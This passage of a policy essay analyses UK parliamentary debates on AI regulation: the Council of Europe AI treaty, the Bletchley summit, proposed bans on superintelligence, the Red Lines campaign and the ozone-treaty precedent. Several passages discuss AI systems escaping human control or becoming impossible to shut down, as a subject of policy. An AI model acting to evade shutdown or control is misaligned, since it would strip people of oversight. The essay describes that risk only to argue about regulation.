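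On 23 June, five weeks after the EU ratified the treaty, Clement-Jones raised ratification again. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records him asking when Britain would ratify and how it would implement the treaty, given the government's statement that existing laws "will be enhanced". He also asked whether it was time to champion binding international obligations over voluntary commitments. Lloyd replied that the treaty was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and gave states "broad discretion" over implementation, "including sector-led regulation". Her reply at least partly answered the question about implementation, but she gave no date for ratification and did not identify any law that ministers would enhance.

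### How binding are the "binding duties"?

Lloyd's reply is the government's main objection to Clement-Jones's description. The first half of it, that the treaty introduces no new human rights, is correct, and Vallance had said the same in 2024. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty aims to make public and private uses of AI comply with each state's existing obligations.

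But a treaty can create new duties without creating new rights. Job applicants in Britain already have a right not to suffer discrimination. The treaty would add a duty on the government to ensure that someone assesses the risk of discrimination, documents it and gives applicants enough information to challenge a decision. Clement-Jones was talking about duties of this kind, so Lloyd's answer does not contradict him.

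She was also right that sector-led regulation can satisfy the treaty. The treaty does not require a general AI law or a single regulator, so Clement-Jones cannot use it to prove that Britain needs either. But ministers have not explained how their statements fit together. They should be able to name any gaps between existing law and the treaty's requirements. If there are none, it is hard to see what ratification would enhance or why the preparations are so extensive.

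In the October 2024 exchange, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer and former defence secretary, objected that, at the insistence of the United States, Article 3 let governments choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private firms, "including those operating at the state's behest". He also called its enforcement procedures "somewhat vague" and asked how the treaty would affect companies that supply facial recognition software to the Home Office and the police.

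Browne was right that governments have a choice, but he overstated its extent. Companies acting on behalf of public authorities have the same full duties as the authorities themselves. Vallance made roughly this point about public bodies that use private firms. Police use of facial recognition would normally fall within the treaty unless the government treated it as a national security matter. For other companies, a government can choose how to address the risks but cannot ignore them. Even so, the phrase "other appropriate measures" is loose enough that Britain could point to its equality and data protection laws and do little more.

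Browne's criticism is stronger on enforcement, which Vallance did not address. Article 23 sets up a conference of the participating governments, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes but cannot fine anyone. Each government must report on its progress within two years of joining, and any government can leave with about three months' notice.

Article 26, which Browne did not mention, is the treaty's most demanding provision. It requires each government to have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do the job. This bears on Clement-Jones's question about regulators. Computer Weekly, reporting on a hearing of the Joint Committee in February 2026, counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI and says they need more funding and closer cooperation. A government that ratified the treaty but left them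 short of money would have trouble claiming it had complied.

The phrase "binding duties" is therefore accurate, though it makes the treaty sound tougher than it is. A government that joins must achieve certain results, but it has wide discretion over how to do so and faces little more than criticism if it fails.

### What ratification would change

Ratification would not in itself change British law, because a treaty takes effect in domestic law only when Parliament legislates. An applicant rejected by the Leeds firm's software could not sue the firm or the employer under the treaty. Ratification also would not give Britain an AI regulator or require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

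Ratification would still require the government to declare how it will deal with private companies, designate an oversight body and, within two years, report to the other governments on what it has done. Clement-Jones and other peers could then ask ministers about specific commitments, and those questions would be harder to deflect than requests for a ratification date.

The most likely changes to the law concern private companies. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the Joint Committee, pointed out to Narayan that the Human Rights Act covers only public authorities, which leaves a potential gap when a private company uses AI. He replied that equality law applies to private employers. That helps an applicant who can show discrimination, but it doesn't give her an explanation of how the software scored her. Narayan also accepted that most British regulators check compliance after a product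 is released. Ministers could probably keep that arrangement, since the treaty requires earlier testing only where appropriate.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has since asked for much more than the treaty requires. In its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), prior approval for some high-risk systems. The government had two months to respond. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

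The treaty does less for regulatory interoperability than Clement-Jones's other proposals. The EU can meet its duties under the treaty through the AI Act, and Britain can meet them through its separate regulators. The treaty does not oblige the German authorities to accept an assessment that the Leeds firm had carried out for a British regulator.

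## From the Bletchley summit to a call for binding limits

The Framework Convention has little bearing on how companies develop their most powerful models. Rishi Sunak's government took up that subject at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

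The countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that frontier AI brings opportunities and risks and promised to work together to understand them. Some governments and companies also agreed a voluntary plan for safety testing. The governments would build their own ability to evaluate models, and the companies would support independent tests of their next models. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do this work, later renaming it the AI Security Institute. Britain also commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science.

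### The summit his committee proposed in 2018

In its report of April 2018, more than five years before the Bletchley summit, Clement-Jones's Lords committee recommended that the government hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would take part "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) quoted this recommendation but did not say whether ministers would hold a summit. It instead described new British institutions and a funding package of up to £0.95 billion.

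Sunak's Bletchley summit came four years after the committee's deadline and focused on the safety of frontier models, whereas the committee had wanted an ethical framework for AI in general.

Clement-Jones's view of domestic law has changed considerably since that report. His committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing sector regulators were best placed to handle AI. Ministers agreed, and today's ministers make much the same case for regulation at the point of use. The words "at this stage" left him room to change his mind. ChatGPT, which fits no single regulator's field, appeared more than four years after the report, and he told CXOTalk in 2023 that the speed of such systems had surprised everyone.

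### What he said before and after Bletchley

His main complaint in 2023 was that ministers talked about extreme risks without proposing a law to deal with them. On 26 June he asked Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, how a "tentative and voluntary" White Paper fitted with the prime minister's talk of an existential threat, and whether "a screeching U-turn" was coming. Hansard records Camrose denying that the White Paper was tentative. He said it was meant to avoid duplicating regulators' work and to remain adaptable as the technology changed. He also said he would not envisage excluding China from talks on frontier risks.

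Clement-Jones agreed with him about China. In his July interview with CXOTalk, he called the White Paper "very weak" on regulation but strongly supported the summit. He wanted the Chinese government and Chinese technologists there alongside leaders from the EU and the US Congress. He thought the attendees might not agree on how much to regulate, but could agree on standards for safety, freedom from bias, transparency and accountability.

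He got some of what he wanted. China took part, and the chair's summary lists China's governance framework among those participants described. Participants agreed on the need for common international safety standards that scientists could measure, but they did not write any. Many also said that countries' rules can be interoperable without being identical, which is close to his position.

On 24 October, a week before the summit, he quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. He then asked ministers to put "more risk and regulatory meat in their AI sandwich". According to Hansard, Camrose replied that it was too early to regulate because nobody yet understood AI's risks or potential well enough. He said premature rules would burden businesses or fail to protect people from dangers nobody had yet noticed.

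On 14 November, Clement-Jones asked Camrose whether he was embarrassed that the government seemed to put regulating London's pedicabs ahead of regulating AI. The King's Speech a week earlier had included a pedicabs bill but no general AI bill. Camrose replied that he was "not embarrassed in the slightest", according to Hansard. He quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun as saying that regulating AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925. He said Britain would look for evidence first and base regulation on it.

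The aviation comparison weakens Camrose's argument. Governments were already regulating commercial flights by 1925. The 1919 Paris Convention required aircraft flying between countries to have certificates of airworthiness and their pilots to have licences.

His case against detailed rules was stronger, since a government that does not know which dangers matter can easily restrict the wrong thing. But that is no reason to keep testing voluntary, because compulsory tests and incident reports would produce the evidence he was waiting for. Several participants at Bletchley had already gone further than he did, suggesting that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". There was also a suggestion that developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them.

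In a March 2024 speech on Holmes's AI bill, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, Clement-Jones said the summit "seemed to address" existential risk but that AI also brought misinformation, child sexual abuse material and too much power for big technology companies. He added that discussing existential risk was one thing, "but going on not to regulate is quite another". His account of the summit was a little unfair, because participants also discussed elections, crime, bias and inequality and called for equal urgency on them, though the summit's main results concerned frontier models.

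### From rejecting a pause to backing a ban

In the July 2023 interview, Clement-Jones said many technologists wanted "a moratorium on further development, pending regulation", but that he did not accept this. He said he perhaps had more faith in politicians' ability to move fast. His remark about a moratorium probably referred to a March 2023 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

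By 26 January 2026 he sounded much less patient. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, he reminded Baroness Lloyd that day of Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation and asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published a consultation. Lloyd replied that existing regulators were already acting and that she would not speculate about future legislation.

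Three days later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, which Clement-Jones defined as AI "surpassing human intelligence across all domains". In his speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Clement-Jones said he was "increasingly alarmed" and that no method existed to control AI systems smarter than people. He said this was why he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for internationally agreed bans on certain AI uses or behaviours. He said these included a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to do it safely and the public strongly supports it.

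This change is real but smaller than it first appears, because someone can consistently oppose a general pause and support a ban on superintelligence. The 2023 letter proposed a short pause in training all the most powerful new models. A ban on superintelligence would have no fixed end date but would allow other AI development to continue. A signatory of the later proposal makes the same distinction in Asia Times, calling the proposal a ban and "not a call for a temporary pause".

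Clement-Jones was also worried about advanced AI in 2023, when he told CXOTalk that if regulators did not start before artificial general intelligence arrived, "it'll be too late". He seems to have since lost faith that politicians will act quickly.

In practice, though, a ban on superintelligence might resemble a pause. Developers may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a government would have to license or stop some runs well before one did. How early it would have to act depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", which is a lower bar than Clement-Jones's "all domains". Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits as a crossbench peer, said that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman at its one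 task. A treaty would have to specify whether such systems were allowed.

### What the Red Lines campaign asks for

Clement-Jones misdescribed the campaign he had joined. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its text does not propose a ban on superintelligence. The organisers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific red lines and leaves the details to scientists and diplomats.

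As examples, they suggest that governments might prohibit giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, or developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control. The last rule would prohibit an uncontrollable superintelligence but permit one that its developers could reliably switch off.

His wording closely follows a different document, the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Like his speech, the statement makes "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" the conditions for lifting a prohibition. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported the statement on 22 October 2025, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives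 its full text. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee described it separately in the same Lords debate. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton support both campaigns, so the two are easy to confuse.

The mistake matters because it makes support for a ban look broader than it is. The Red Lines signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Clement-Jones told peers that superintelligence was the explicit goal of major AI companies, so his account implies that senior people at those companies had called for a ban on their employers' goal, when they had actually signed something much milder.

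He also left unclear exactly what he wants British ministers to do. He listed the proposals of ControlAI, a campaign group that more than 100 British parliamentarians support. The proposals include banning the deliberate development of superintelligence, licensing advanced AI and requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment. But he ended by saying only that it was "clear what the Government should do".

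His best argument in the speech holds even without a ban. He said that regulating how people use AI fails once a system is more intelligent than the regulator, because by then people have lost control of it. A weaker system could also cause harm during testing, before any customer had used it. In both cases, someone has to check models during development.

Lloyd replied that the AI Security Institute already does this (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said it had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with the companies, which she thought was "the best way to proceed". She did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, but he wanted ministers to consult on giving the institute statutory powers and legally requiring companies to open their models for testing. His proposal would address much of Clement-Jones's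 complaint without requiring agreement with the United States or China.

### The ozone comparison

Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that a worldwide agreement was possible. He said every country signed it within two years, despite the Cold War.

That is wrong. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) lists only 46 signatures, including one from the European Community, with the last in September 1988. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol reached all 196 parties only when Timor-Leste ratified it in September 2009, according to UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009). That was 22 years after it opened for signature.

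He was right about the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union ratified in 1988, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after the first signatures. But China and India joined later, each on the day it accepted a 1990 amendment that set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. That delay matters for AI because a treaty on superintelligence would need China from the start, and might need to offer it something in return.

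The comparison has other weaknesses. Governments can check compliance with the ozone treaty because countries report their production and trade, and scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists found an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. AI leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors could find a large data centre from its electricity use, but they could not tell from outside what it was training, and a thief can copy a finished model.

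Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, told the debate that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it undetected. He was probably right that a government could conceal what its data centres were doing. But al-Qaeda is a poor example, because developing frontier models takes enormous computing power. Clement-Jones made this point in 2023, when he said only a few big technology companies could build such systems. The Red Lines organisers suggest an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would be more practical while so few companies can build them.

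Industry also had substitutes for the banned chemicals, so manufacturers could keep selling refrigerators, although some of the replacement gases later caused other problems. Supporters of a superintelligence ban say that controllable AI tools for medicine, energy and education can be substitutes too. Those tools may satisfy a hospital, but a less capable system won't meet the needs of a company or an army that wants to be ahead of its rivals.

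Rivalry is the biggest difference. No country gained military power by keeping its old refrigerants, and countries outside the treaty faced trade restrictions, which a later amendment extended to more chemicals (UNEP, 2014). With AI, a country that stayed outside a ban could gain an advantage from everyone else's restraint. Markham called it "probably a winner-takes-all world" and feared that a one-sided moratorium would constrain the West. Hunt had proposed an international moratorium, not a one-sided one, but Markham's fear would still apply if one country secretly broke the agreement.

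Hunt answered that no nation, including the United States and China, has an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. If superintelligence really is uncontrollable, every government has a reason to stop because winning the race is worth nothing, though one that thinks it can control the technology will still see a reason to continue. Governments accepted the ozone treaty partly because they came to agree on the danger, but Tarassenko told peers that AI experts still disagree about how close superintelligence is.

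The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Hunt cited, is a better precedent because it deals with weapons and military rivals. The Red Lines organisers say its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, all that governments had declared. The convention too took longer than Clement-Jones's two years, entering into force four years after it opened for signature in 1993.

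### Voluntary commitments and the end-of-2026 deadline

According to Hansard, Clement-Jones urged Lloyd on 23 June 2026 to champion binding international obligations, saying voluntary commitments had "clearly failed to hold either Governments or developers to account". She replied about the Framework Convention and did not defend voluntary commitments.

"Clearly failed" is too strong a judgement on everything that followed Bletchley. The institute's 30 or more tests happened because companies cooperated, and Lloyd had said in January that developers used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. But Clement-Jones was talking about accountability, and he had a good point there, because neither a company that refuses a voluntary test nor a government that lets its promises lapse breaks any law.

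In the same exchange, Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer, said that any international agreement depended on China and the United States, and that the Americans would rather lead the world in AI than regulate it internationally. Lloyd responded by describing Britain's investments in AI.

The Red Lines campaign has run into this problem. Its organisers hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that UN talks in Geneva in July would produce a clear list. By the end of the year they wanted either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing countries to launch them. Even that plan would only have started treaty talks by the date in the original call. The organisers report that six workshops kept identifying the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive hacking. This agreement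 among specialists is useful, but it does not commit any government.

Some UN officials have taken up the idea. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines. Two weeks later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026).

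By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted, and they will almost certainly miss its deadline. On 24 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted countries to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), which would mean late 2027.

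In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents reached a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had much to gain from handing those decisions to a machine, so they gave up little by agreeing. A ban on superintelligence would require both to abandon a race that each may still expect to win.
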